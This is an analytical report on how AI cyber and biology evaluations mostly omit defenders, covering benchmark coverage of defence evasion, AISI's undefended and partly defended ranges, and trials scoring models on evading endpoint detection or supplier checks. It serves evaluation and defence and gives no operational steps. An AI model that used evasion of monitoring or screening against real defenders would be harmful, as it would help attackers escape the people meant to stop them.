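# Detection Evasion in AI Cyber and Biological Evaluations: How Rarely It Is Tested and Whether It Matters

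## What attackers have to hide, and from whom

Cyberattacks and biological attacks are two of the main dangers that AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test AI models for. A typical test measures whether a model can carry out, or help a person carry out, technical steps of an attack such as breaking into a computer or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Real attackers must also finish those steps before somebody intervenes. An intruder with the skills to copy a company's files will fail if an engineer disconnects the server halfway through, as will a person able to grow a pathogen if a supplier refuses the order and calls the police.

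Operational security is an attacker's practice of hiding their identity, plans and activity from anyone who could stop them. Detection evasion is one part of it, and means carrying out a particular step without the defender noticing. An attacker can succeed at one and fail at the other, for example by getting an action past monitoring software and then telling a friend who reports it.

### The attack chain

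An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, from planning to the final harm. The idea is old and standard in computer security. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes how its members use existing chains to work out where a model might help an attacker most. The stages include reconnaissance, initial entry, privilege escalation (gaining wider rights on a machine), lateral movement (moving between machines) and the final objective, which may be theft, disruption or destruction.

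Another common reference is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques grounded in real-world observation. ATT&CK groups attackers' actions by purpose. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its April release split the "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth", which covers keeping out of sight, and "Defense Impairment", which covers interfering with the defences. In practice an attacker has to stay hidden from the first stage to the last, though listing such a category alongside reconnaissance and lateral movement can make hiding look like a single stage.

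For biological attacks, the usual starting point is the risk chain model in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020). Later papers divide the chain differently. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) uses five steps, from ideation to delivery. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) has a planning phase (ideation, then research planning) and a physical phase (acquiring materials, physical handling, release and possible spread). All of these are simplifications. Batalis warns that real projects double back and repeat steps, and Walsh warns that a given plot may skip some.

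Sandberg and Nelson asked what sort of actor would most likely be behind a biological attack. They assumed that an actor's chance of success at each independent step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that power follows a power law, so that weak actors far outnumber strong ones. If the chance at each step is *s*, the chance of getting through *n* equally hard steps is *sⁿ*, so each added step reduces a weak actor's chance by a larger proportion than a strong actor's. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong actor succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, and that there are ten weak actors for every strong one. Over five steps, the strong actor gets through 59% of the time and each weak one 3%, so the strong actor is about twice as likely to be the culprit as all ten weak ones together. Over two steps, the figures are 81% and 25%, and the weak actors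 together are about three times as likely to be the culprit as the strong one.

This is why people worry about any technology that shortens the chain. Qureshi and colleagues rely on this result in judging that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of their seven steps easier, all of them technical. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. If staying hidden is harder than any of the laboratory work, help with that work adds less danger than the number of steps it eases would suggest. The laboratory work is the main barrier if hiding is easy.

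Neither Batalis's stages nor the tasks that Qureshi and colleagues describe include concealment. Leaving it out of a chain of stages is reasonable, because attackers may have something to hide at any stage. Planning leaves search histories and conversations, acquisition leaves orders and payments, and physical work requires premises that other people may enter. A network intruder leaves records on each machine they use.

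A trace left at an early stage can expose an attacker at a later one, so the risks at each stage are not independent, although the simple model treats them as if they were. Batalis reports a proposal for a shared customer verification system, in which a pattern across several suppliers could look suspicious even if no single order did.

An intruder's chance of being noticed depends on how long the attack takes as well as how many steps it has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. An intruder who finishes in two days goes unnoticed 90% of the time, while one who takes thirty days to complete the same steps goes unnoticed only 21% of the time. Treating "avoid detection" as one more step in the chain would leave out this effect of time.

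### Who is looking, and when they can act

An intruder inside an organisation's network is likely to meet endpoint defences first. This software runs on computers and servers, where it records activity, raises alerts and can block or isolate a machine. It can act as soon as the attacker reaches a machine that runs it, which in most attacks means from initial entry onwards. Network monitoring covers traffic between machines and with the outside world. It may detect reconnaissance before entry, lateral movement after it, or stolen data leaving the network.

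Software can stop some actions automatically, but much of the judgement falls to incident responders, who investigate alerts and remove intruders. They have to decide whether an alert reflects a real intrusion, find out how far it has spread, and shut the attacker out without disrupting the organisation's own work too much. They usually get involved only after something has looked wrong. Large organisations may have responders on duty around the clock, while a small firm may have to call a contractor.

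AI providers are a newer kind of defender. They can act earlier than other defenders when an attacker consults a model during planning, before touching the target. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers, often language models themselves, that screen requests and answers for signs of malicious intent during a conversation. It also describes limits on who may use which capabilities, and developers sharing information with governments and other organisations that can defend themselves. For biology, Batalis similarly proposes logging what users ask, setting alerts for unusual patterns, and keeping records that could help investigators after an attack. These measures all depend on the developer running the model on its own systems, where it can see the traffic.

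Biology offers more opportunities to detect an attacker because the work is physical. In purchase monitoring, suppliers check who orders biological materials, synthetic DNA or equipment, and what they order. Batalis divides the customer checks into whether customers are who they say they are, whether they have the credentials for the product, and whether they have a valid use for it. These checks happen at the acquisition stage, before the attacker has anything dangerous. Batalis also records proposals to extend customer screening to companies that do laboratory work for hire, which would add a check at the handling stage.

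Informants and police can expose an attacker at any stage. A relative, a colleague or a member of the attacker's own group may learn of the intention before planning begins, or may notice odd behaviour months later. Police and intelligence agencies can act on such reports or find plots through their own investigations. Batalis writes that once an attacker has prepared an agent, the main safeguard left is for these agencies to find out and step in before release.

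After an agent is released, detection depends on biosurveillance, the systems that monitor people, animals and the environment for unusual disease or pathogens. Most of these systems have nothing to find before release, because usually nobody is ill and the agent is not yet in the environment. An attacker who fell ill while preparing the agent would be an exception. Biosurveillance therefore limits the harm of an attack but seldom prevents one.

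Walsh describes each risk scenario by its probability and its consequence, and compares the same scenario with and without AI. Supplier screening affects the probability that the attacker completes the steps, while vaccines, antibiotics and other response preparations affect the consequence, meaning how many people suffer once the attacker has succeeded.

An attacker's choice of disease can affect both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. Walsh imagines somebody who wants to make voters ill before a local election. A more severe disease would do more damage per case, but the agent might be harder to acquire, and the illness might provoke a larger public health response that reduces the total harm.

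Defenders can also deter attacks before they start. Batalis lists better biosurveillance and better means of tracing an agent to its source as deterrents, because people may be less inclined to pursue a biological weapon if they expect to fail or be caught. This benefit is hard to measure because the deterred plots never begin.

### Alerts, responses and identification

The phrase "evaded detection" can mean that an attacker avoided an alert, avoided a response in time, or avoided identification afterwards. Writers often treat these as the same thing, but an attacker can achieve one without the others.

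An attacker avoids an alert when no person or system registers anything suspicious. Many attackers trigger alerts and succeed anyway. If an intruder starts destroying files at three in the morning, the endpoint defences may raise dozens of alerts, but the files may be gone before anyone reads them. A biological attack can also succeed despite prompt detection, though over a longer period. Doctors may recognise an unusual cluster of illness within days of the first cases, but by then the attacker has already achieved his aim. A plot can also fail without being detected, as when a supplier declines an order because the paperwork is incomplete and doesn't suspect an attack.

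Identification, or attribution, means establishing who was responsible. Incident responders can remove an intruder from a network without ever learning who it was. Batalis uses "bioattribution" to mean determining the source of a biological agent, natural or engineered. Even after investigators firmly establish the source, they still have to connect a person to it. Attribution usually comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can stop a repeat attacker, and the prospect of it may deter others.

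How much each of these matters depends on the attacker. Spies who want to read a ministry's mail for a year need to avoid all alerts, or at least any alert that somebody takes seriously. Extortionists routinely reveal themselves to the victim, but they need to avoid arrest. A lone attacker who expects to die or go to prison may care only about finishing before anyone arrives. Counting alerts therefore doesn't measure whether anyone would have stopped the attack, which depends on what responders do with the alerts and how fast.

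### The kinds of test

Evaluators mostly want to know about uplift, which is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Few tests measure uplift directly, and most instead measure something easier to measure that should correlate with it.

Question sets are the cheapest evaluations to run. A model answers multiple-choice or open questions, and evaluators compare its answers with a key or with expert judgement. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes sets on hazardous biological knowledge, and others in which the model must find the errors in a laboratory protocol. Such tests are easy to repeat across many models, but they become less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that questions leak into training data, and that evaluators can no longer use a set to distinguish between models once they score near the top.

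A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise, scored by whether the player recovers a hidden string, called the flag. The model acts as an agent that runs commands and reads the results, so the task tests practical skill as well as knowledge. But the evaluators tell the model there is a flag to find, whereas a real intruder often does not know what a network contains or which way in will work.

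A cyber range is a simulated network where evaluators can safely run a multi-step attack. The model has to link the stages of the attack, from reconnaissance to the objective, across several machines. The Forum cautions that ranges may still fail to reflect reality because nobody is defending them. In a defended range, software, people or AI agents watch for the attacker and respond.

A defended network is also different from a "hardened" one. Hardening includes measures such as up-to-date software and strong login checks, which make each step of an attack more difficult whether or not anyone is watching. Several of the company thresholds for dangerous cyber capability that the Forum lists refer to hardened or well-protected targets, while Anthropic's refers to network intrusions that are hard to detect.

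Evaluators can't stage a whole biological attack, so they sometimes have people write attack plans and ask experts to score them. Walsh describes a 2024 OpenAI study with 100 participants, all of whom had internet access and half of whom also had a chatbot. They wrote answers to five tasks that corresponded roughly to the five steps of his chain. Experts scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, where 10 meant it contained every key step. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

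Walsh then used the scores as stand-ins for the probability of success at each step, multiplied the five together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed 100,000 deaths from a successful attack. The expected toll was 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. He offers this as a theoretical exercise. An average gain of a little over a quarter at each step is enough to more than triple the product. The estimate is also far removed from an actual attack, because the scores rate written plans rather than completed laboratory procedures, and a mark for including the key steps does not measure whether a supplier or a neighbour would have become suspicious.

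Laboratory trials close the first of those gaps. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and count how many complete real procedures at the bench, which directly measures uplift for the part of the chain they test. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, bases one of his warning thresholds on such a trial, in which AI would have to enable a further 10% of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree to make a virus in the laboratory. He pairs it with a second threshold, which would require an expert panel to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. His risk model, which takes these results as inputs, has separate parameters for the share of people who could make the virus and the share who "would still be caught or stopped".

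## What AI cyber tests include of a defended network

Most tests of AI hacking ability include nothing on the network to detect the model. It can scan every machine or try one login after another with no penalty except the time spent. Some newer tests run security software on the network, and a few contain tasks about getting past it. Tests rarely include a person who responds to the intruder.

A test network described as having "defences" may have anything from alerts that nobody reads to a response that ends the attack. Evaluators may count the alerts and report them with the result, or ignore them. The success rate reflects detection only if being detected could have lowered it.

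### Question sets and capture-the-flag tasks

A model that only answers questions about hacking doesn't act on a network, so a defender would have nothing to detect. The questions may still cover how to avoid detection. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, describe one public question set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as covering every stage of an attack, including what an intruder does after breaking in. But a model can know how intruders avoid detection without being able to do it on an unfamiliar network.

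Capture-the-flag tasks give the model a real machine to attack, though usually an unguarded one. Mahmoud Ghanem builds cyber ranges at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the typical task as a few containers (small, isolated software environments) on a flat network, where each container can reach all the others. Ghanem said tasks with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, and that an agent's ability to avoid getting caught is "probably the first thing that I want to check".

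The format can include a defender. Ghanem thought a builder could add a monitor to an existing task, but AISI mostly chose to build new environments.

The best models have almost reached the limit of what this format can measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI estimates that each of these six would take a human expert eight hours or more. The tasks test how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in self-contained setups, so even a higher score would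 not show whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

### How much of the attack chain benchmarks cover

Missotten and colleagues sorted the tasks in six of the more developed and better documented benchmarks by the tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, to see how much of an attack the benchmarks cover. They used the version of ATT&CK from before "Defense Evasion" was split. For five benchmarks (NYU CTF Bench, 3CB, AutoAttacker, GoAD and AI-Pentest-Benchmark), they relied on what the creators had said about their tasks. They classified the sixth, MHBench, themselves from its published description. The table gives the share of tasks on defence evasion and the share on the four tactics that require a foothold in the network: keeping access, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and collecting data.

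| Benchmark | Setting | Defence evasion | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | Mostly single machines | 23% | 25% |
| 3CB | About one machine per task | 13% | 33% |
| AutoAttacker | Several connected machines | 11% | 28% |
| MHBench | Ten networks of 25 to 50 machines | 0% | 42% |
| GoAD | A simulated Windows company network | 0% | 10% |
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | Mainly reconnaissance and early steps | 0% | 15% |

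Half of the benchmarks have no evasion tasks. One of these is MHBench, which Missotten and colleagues consider the strongest in concept because it has large networks and attacks that run from start to finish. NYU CTF Bench, which consists mostly of puzzles on a single machine, has the largest share of evasion tasks.

The 23% probably overstates how much the benchmark tests evasion. ATT&CK labels describe what a task resembles, and a puzzle about disguised code can resemble evasion even if no software on the machine would detect anything. Missotten and colleagues have the same doubt about the benchmark's tasks on keeping access. They think these tasks reflect how the puzzles were categorised more than what an intruder would do on a company network. They also warn that adequate coverage on paper doesn't make the individual tasks complex or realistic.

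Part of the explanation is that these six benchmarks are modelled on human penetration tests. Security firms distinguish penetration testing, where testers exploit particular weaknesses to prove that they are real, from red teaming, where testers simulate a whole campaign to find out whether the organisation detects it and responds. A penetration test can therefore succeed completely without anyone checking what the defenders saw. Missotten and colleagues add that language models tend to issue poor commands when they lose track of a long task, which could raise their detection rate in a red-team exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the same poor commands just lead to a few more attempts.

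### AISI's first two ranges

In his February 2025 talk, Ghanem described AISI's plans for better ranges, with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and defensive tools set up realistically enough to measure whether an agent triggers them. The attacks would start with the intruder already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in and AISI was more interested in what a model could do afterwards.

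The range with the best-known results is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

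The institute's other range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. AISI reports that a newer version of the model, which it received later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

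AISI said in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The later post describes the simulated networks as "undefended".

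AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and found that models kept making progress as they used more of them. A larger budget lets a model try more times to get past each obstacle. On a defended network, the extra tries would also give defenders more to notice, so some of the improvement from larger budgets might disappear. AISI's results cannot show how much, because its tests had no penalty for being detected.

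The lack of defenders on these ranges hardly mattered while models were failing, because a model that can't cross an unguarded network is unlikely to cross a guarded one. Success is harder to interpret, since it doesn't show whether the model would still have succeeded if someone had intervened. AISI wrote that environments without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models, and that its future work would use ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

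### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route, so a model had to find one the designers did not know about. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

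The simulated network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, with the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the test infrastructure cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

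The news site Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was monitoring the network and responding. According to Thesis9, the test therefore left open whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

Automated controls still make this a better test than The Last Ones. When a control blocks an action, the model has to look for another way, which takes time, and a weaker model may not find one. A security team could also connect blocked actions on different machines and shut the intruder out of all those machines. The two Astra models did not face that risk, however many of their actions the controls blocked.

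Thesis9 gives solve rates, times and costs for the runs, but not the number of alerts they triggered. A run counts as solved whether it triggers no alerts or hundreds, so a result of 12 out of 12 doesn't show how noisy the intruder was. AISI's description of the runs gives some reason to suspect they were noisy. It said both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. This usually involves many failed attempts, each of which could be detected on a monitored network.

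Constantin reports a median run time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A security team on duty around the clock would have had about that long to find the model. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If successive models keep getting faster, defenders will have less time to act even if the models get no better at hiding.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI's earlier ranges began that way by design. The results therefore provide little evidence about breaking in from outside, a step where defenders could also notice an attack. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

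Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 observes that a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. Real employees can make detection easier by reporting something odd, but they also make it harder by generating a lot of harmless activity that responders have to tell apart from an attack. Adding a security team to a network with no users would probably make the intruder unrealistically easy to spot.

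AISI says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the skills the range tests, since a model may be capable of more than one range requires. But the solve rate isn't necessarily a floor for success against a company with a security team, because adding responders could only make the attack harder.

The distinction matters because companies use such results to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI places a model in its top category for cyber risk, "Critical", if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion mentions detection, so a model can meet the threshold without any evidence about whether its attacks would be noticed. Thesis9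 reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards, rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and that AISI said its results supported the rating. Anthropic's threshold would require evidence about detection because it refers to intrusions that are hard to detect.

### Tests in which something was watching

AISI has also run AI agents in its own environment with live monitoring. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's research platform. They worked in a staging environment, a separate copy that held no real data but had exactly the same detection systems as the live platform.

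In one part of the exercise, a model running as an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that should have been off limits to that researcher. The agents found several serious flaws. One attack chained five independent steps and let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. A single model found it for less than £150 in computing costs, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

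A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. A test with only the basic system would have made the agents seem undetectable. An evasion score therefore depends on the monitoring as much as on the model, and a score reported without describing the monitoring would be close to meaningless.

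The exercise was a case study of AISI's own security. AISI does not give a detection rate or say whether the advanced system raised its alerts before or after an agent reached the data, a difference that would matter to a responder. AISI lists the agents' goals as gaining wider permissions, reaching other researchers' data and stealing credentials. Those goals did not include staying unnoticed, so the exercise mainly shows how visible agents are when nobody has asked them to hide.

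Google DeepMind made evasion a separate category in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to test models where AI would help attackers most. Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned that the main danger is a collapse in cost, because making an expensive stage of an attack cheap would let people attempt attacks they could not previously afford. Help with a stage that was already cheap would change much less.

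Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and settled on seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They then looked in each chain for bottlenecks, defined as stages that present the attacker with significant hurdles and so give the defender a better opportunity to disrupt the attack. To identify these, they used detailed timelines of past breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

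Operational security was one of the four groups of bottleneck skills in this analysis, and it covered avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting to circumstances. The others were reconnaissance, malware development and exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested these skills with 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. In some of these, the model had to carry out an operation while avoiding detection by systems such as endpoint defences.

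An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. If each challenge belongs to only one group, these percentages fit only one division of the 50: the model solved 6 of 15 challenges on operational security, 3 of 10 on malware development, 1 of 9 on reconnaissance and 1 of 16 on exploitation. In that case, operational security, which is about hiding, accounts for more than half of the challenges it solved.

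Rodriguez and colleagues think this suggests that the model could be moderately effective in helping attackers stay undetected. They also say the operational security challenges may have depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, since simple syntax errors were among the common failures on other challenges. The sample is also small, and 6 successes out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 64%. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the figures are out of date whichever explanation is right.

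The scoring is the more lasting problem. Each challenge was a capture-the-flag task that gave the model 30 commands to find the flag, and an attempt counted as a success if the flag appeared anywhere in the commands or the output. Detection could lower the score only if the challenge was designed so that getting caught kept the model from reaching the flag. The framework also proposes to measure how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, using time to completion, success rate, the expertise required and the ability to repeat an attack on many targets. It doesn't include an alert rate or the chance of getting caught, although arrest or loss of access would be a serious setback for most attackers.

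Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that AI cyber assessments often overlook evasion and persistence, where AI shows significant potential. Other developers have since added something to evade. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in Irregular's Evasion category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes defences on individual machines, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI agents that defend the network.

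### Why builders leave the defender out

Test builders give mostly practical reasons. Ghanem explained that AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, so it invested early in tests that run and grade themselves. A flag suits such tests very well. Measuring whether the model stole data, affected a physical process or set off a monitor takes much more work.

The infrastructure is also harder to build. Capture-the-flag tasks run in containers, which are easy to start and copy but mostly limited to Linux. Company networks usually have Windows machines and firewalls between their parts. AISI considered adding features to its container system but decided that realistic network monitoring would still be difficult. It instead ran full virtual machines on its own physical servers, which gave it control over every part of the network.

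Few people have the skills to build such a range, and Ghanem said that those who do are busy defending real systems, which he thought was probably a good thing. He also thought that even companies with strong security teams seldom maintain a good replica of their own network, because they would rather have their engineers make the real one safer.

Ready-made ranges exist, but their makers designed them for other users. Ghanem said the largest market is for training people. Training ranges often contain little to confuse or mislead the player, and restrict what the player can do so that each exercise teaches one lesson. Other ranges were built in the early 2020s for the AI systems of that time, which learned by trial and error within a fixed set of moves.

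Missotten and colleagues raise the problem of repeatability. Real campaigns can last for months, so evaluators can't easily repeat them, and both the model and the network behave differently from one run to the next. A human security team would add more variation, since responders get tired and learn what to expect after the first few runs.

Human responders would also be expensive. At the median run length, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy total about 185 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs total about 470 hours. A team would have had to watch the network throughout to give each run a live opponent. Zero Energy had already taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

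These difficulties explain the lack of responders better than the lack of any monitoring. AISI already ran two commercial detection systems on its staging platform and could compare what they flagged. Recording alerts during a range run would not require a team on duty, and would at least distinguish successful attacks that triggered few or no alerts from those that triggered many.

| Test | Defender present | Detection scored |
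|---|---|---|
| Question sets | None | No |
| Typical capture-the-flag tasks | Rarely any monitoring | No, only the flag counts |
| AISI's The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | None | No, and alerts carried no penalty |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Automated controls, no security team | No alert count in Thesis9's account |
| AISI's cloud exercise | Two monitoring systems | No score, but AISI reported which system raised alerts |
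| Evasion challenges used by Rodriguez and colleagues | Detection software | Only if detection kept the model from the flag |

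## What AI biology tests include of purchase checks, disease surveillance and police work

AI biology tests usually score whether an answer is correct, a laboratory procedure works or a written plan looks feasible. Most include no supplier, health agency or police force that could detect the activity, so detection can't lower the score. The main exceptions are a few trials in which experts judged whether a written plot would escape notice, and a benchmark for AI agents with a task about the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders.

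### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab describes concealment as part of the biological risk but doesn't test it. The report divides an attack into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Under acquisition, it lists obscuring DNA orders and evading export controls among the tasks a model could help with. It also gives "concealability" as one of its reasons for prioritizing biological threats over chemical ones.

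The lab then tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, which it links mainly to ideation and design, and laboratory troubleshooting, which it links mainly to the build stage. On one set of laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, OpenAI's o4-mini found the critical error 45.1% of the time, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, all 18 models beat the experts' score of 60.5%. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even higher scores would not show whether a supplier would refuse an order from an attacker who followed the models' answers.

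One safeguard, the model's refusal to answer, does affect the results. The lab averaged the rates at which models refused dangerous requests with their error rates on knowledge questions to get a "safety score", so a model can look safe because it knows little or because it declines to answer. But a refusal only affects whether an attacker gets the information from that model. Suppliers and police become involved later, when somebody tries to use the information.

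The report also lists capabilities that the lab did not test for lack of standard benchmarks: autonomous biological research, the use of specialised biological tools, and general-purpose biological models. This list of limitations is incomplete because it omits concealing orders, which the lab also did not test.

Other developers' question sets have the same gap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions on five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Another model graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and all the tested models seemed able to put together information on all five stages. An answer about acquisition might well mention supplier checks, but it is graded for accuracy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise scores its four knowledge benchmarks by the percentage of correct responses.

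Amazon went a little further by having experts judge free-form answers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts scored the model's responses to 120 biology prompts for accuracy, completeness and safety, none of which covered the chance of getting caught. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

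In the same report's cyber evaluation, Amazon's security staff tried to get the model to help write malware that endpoint defences would miss, and concluded that the model's safeguards held up. Amazon treated evading detection as part of the danger in cyber but not in biology, although both evaluations informed the same decision to release the model. The biology experts had no equivalent of the detection software that the cyber team could test against.

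### Which stages the tests cover

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted to find a danger threshold that different AI companies could share. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they divided a biological attack into six stages. The last is evasion, which means getting past DNA screening, biosurveillance and attribution. They assessed seven kinds of test as possible indicators of risk and recorded which stages each one covers. The table rearranges their findings by stage.

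| Stage | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Long-form questions, ProtocolQA, Anthropic's expert uplift trials |
| Acquisition | ProtocolQA, OpenAI's tests of agents using biological tools, Anthropic's trials |
| Enhancement | Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, a test of predicting what genetic sequences do, Anthropic's trials |
| Formulation | TroubleshootingBench, Anthropic's trials |
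| Delivery | Anthropic's trials |
| Evasion | None |

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are sets of questions about laboratory procedures. Anterola and colleagues say Anthropic's uplift trials cover the "full chain", but by this they mean the first five stages. Elsewhere they call the same trials "lab-only", so the trials may cover fewer than five.

The empty row is partly a result of how supplier checks are classified. Anterola and colleagues count getting past DNA screening as evasion, though they also name screening as a barrier to acquisition. Shanghai AI Lab puts concealed orders under acquisition. Under the lab's classification, a screening test would fill part of the acquisition row, but biosurveillance and attribution would remain uncovered. The seven kinds of test are also only a selection, which omits two of the exceptions described below, Amazon's plan-writing trial and the benchmark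 with a DNA-screening task.

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose has the same gap. A model would cross it if experts estimated that the model raised an attacker's chance of success by a large enough amount, with the increase concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. They chose these stages because they think physical work and hands-on skill limit attackers most. A model that mainly helped people avoid investigators would not cross the threshold, however much it helped. They describe the threshold as a target for future work because nobody has yet produced the estimates it requires.

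### Laboratory trials

Laboratory trials are the most realistic tests of technical skill, but they usually start after the point where a supplier could object to an order. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to put a gene into common laboratory bacteria and get them to produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

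On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. One person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so neither comparison is good evidence of uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

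The laboratory supplied all the materials and equipment, so nobody had to place an order or explain what it was for. Observers watched the participants as a sensible safety precaution, so the work was not secret. A participant succeeded if mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules, found traces of the protein in the sample. Nothing a participant did could have made an outsider suspicious, and suspicion would not have changed the score.

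Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is one of the main barriers for novices, because a biological attacker can use commonly available equipment and reagents, whereas a nuclear attacker needs closely controlled material. If so, a trial that concentrates on laboratory work and leaves out purchasing still measures much of what matters. The argument is weaker for orders that suppliers do check, and weaker still for police work, which can stop a plot regardless of the attacker's skill.

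They also suggest ways to make future trials harder, including time limits, mislabelled samples and incomplete sets of reagents. Missing reagents would test whether people can cope with a shortage, but not whether they could order more without arousing suspicion.

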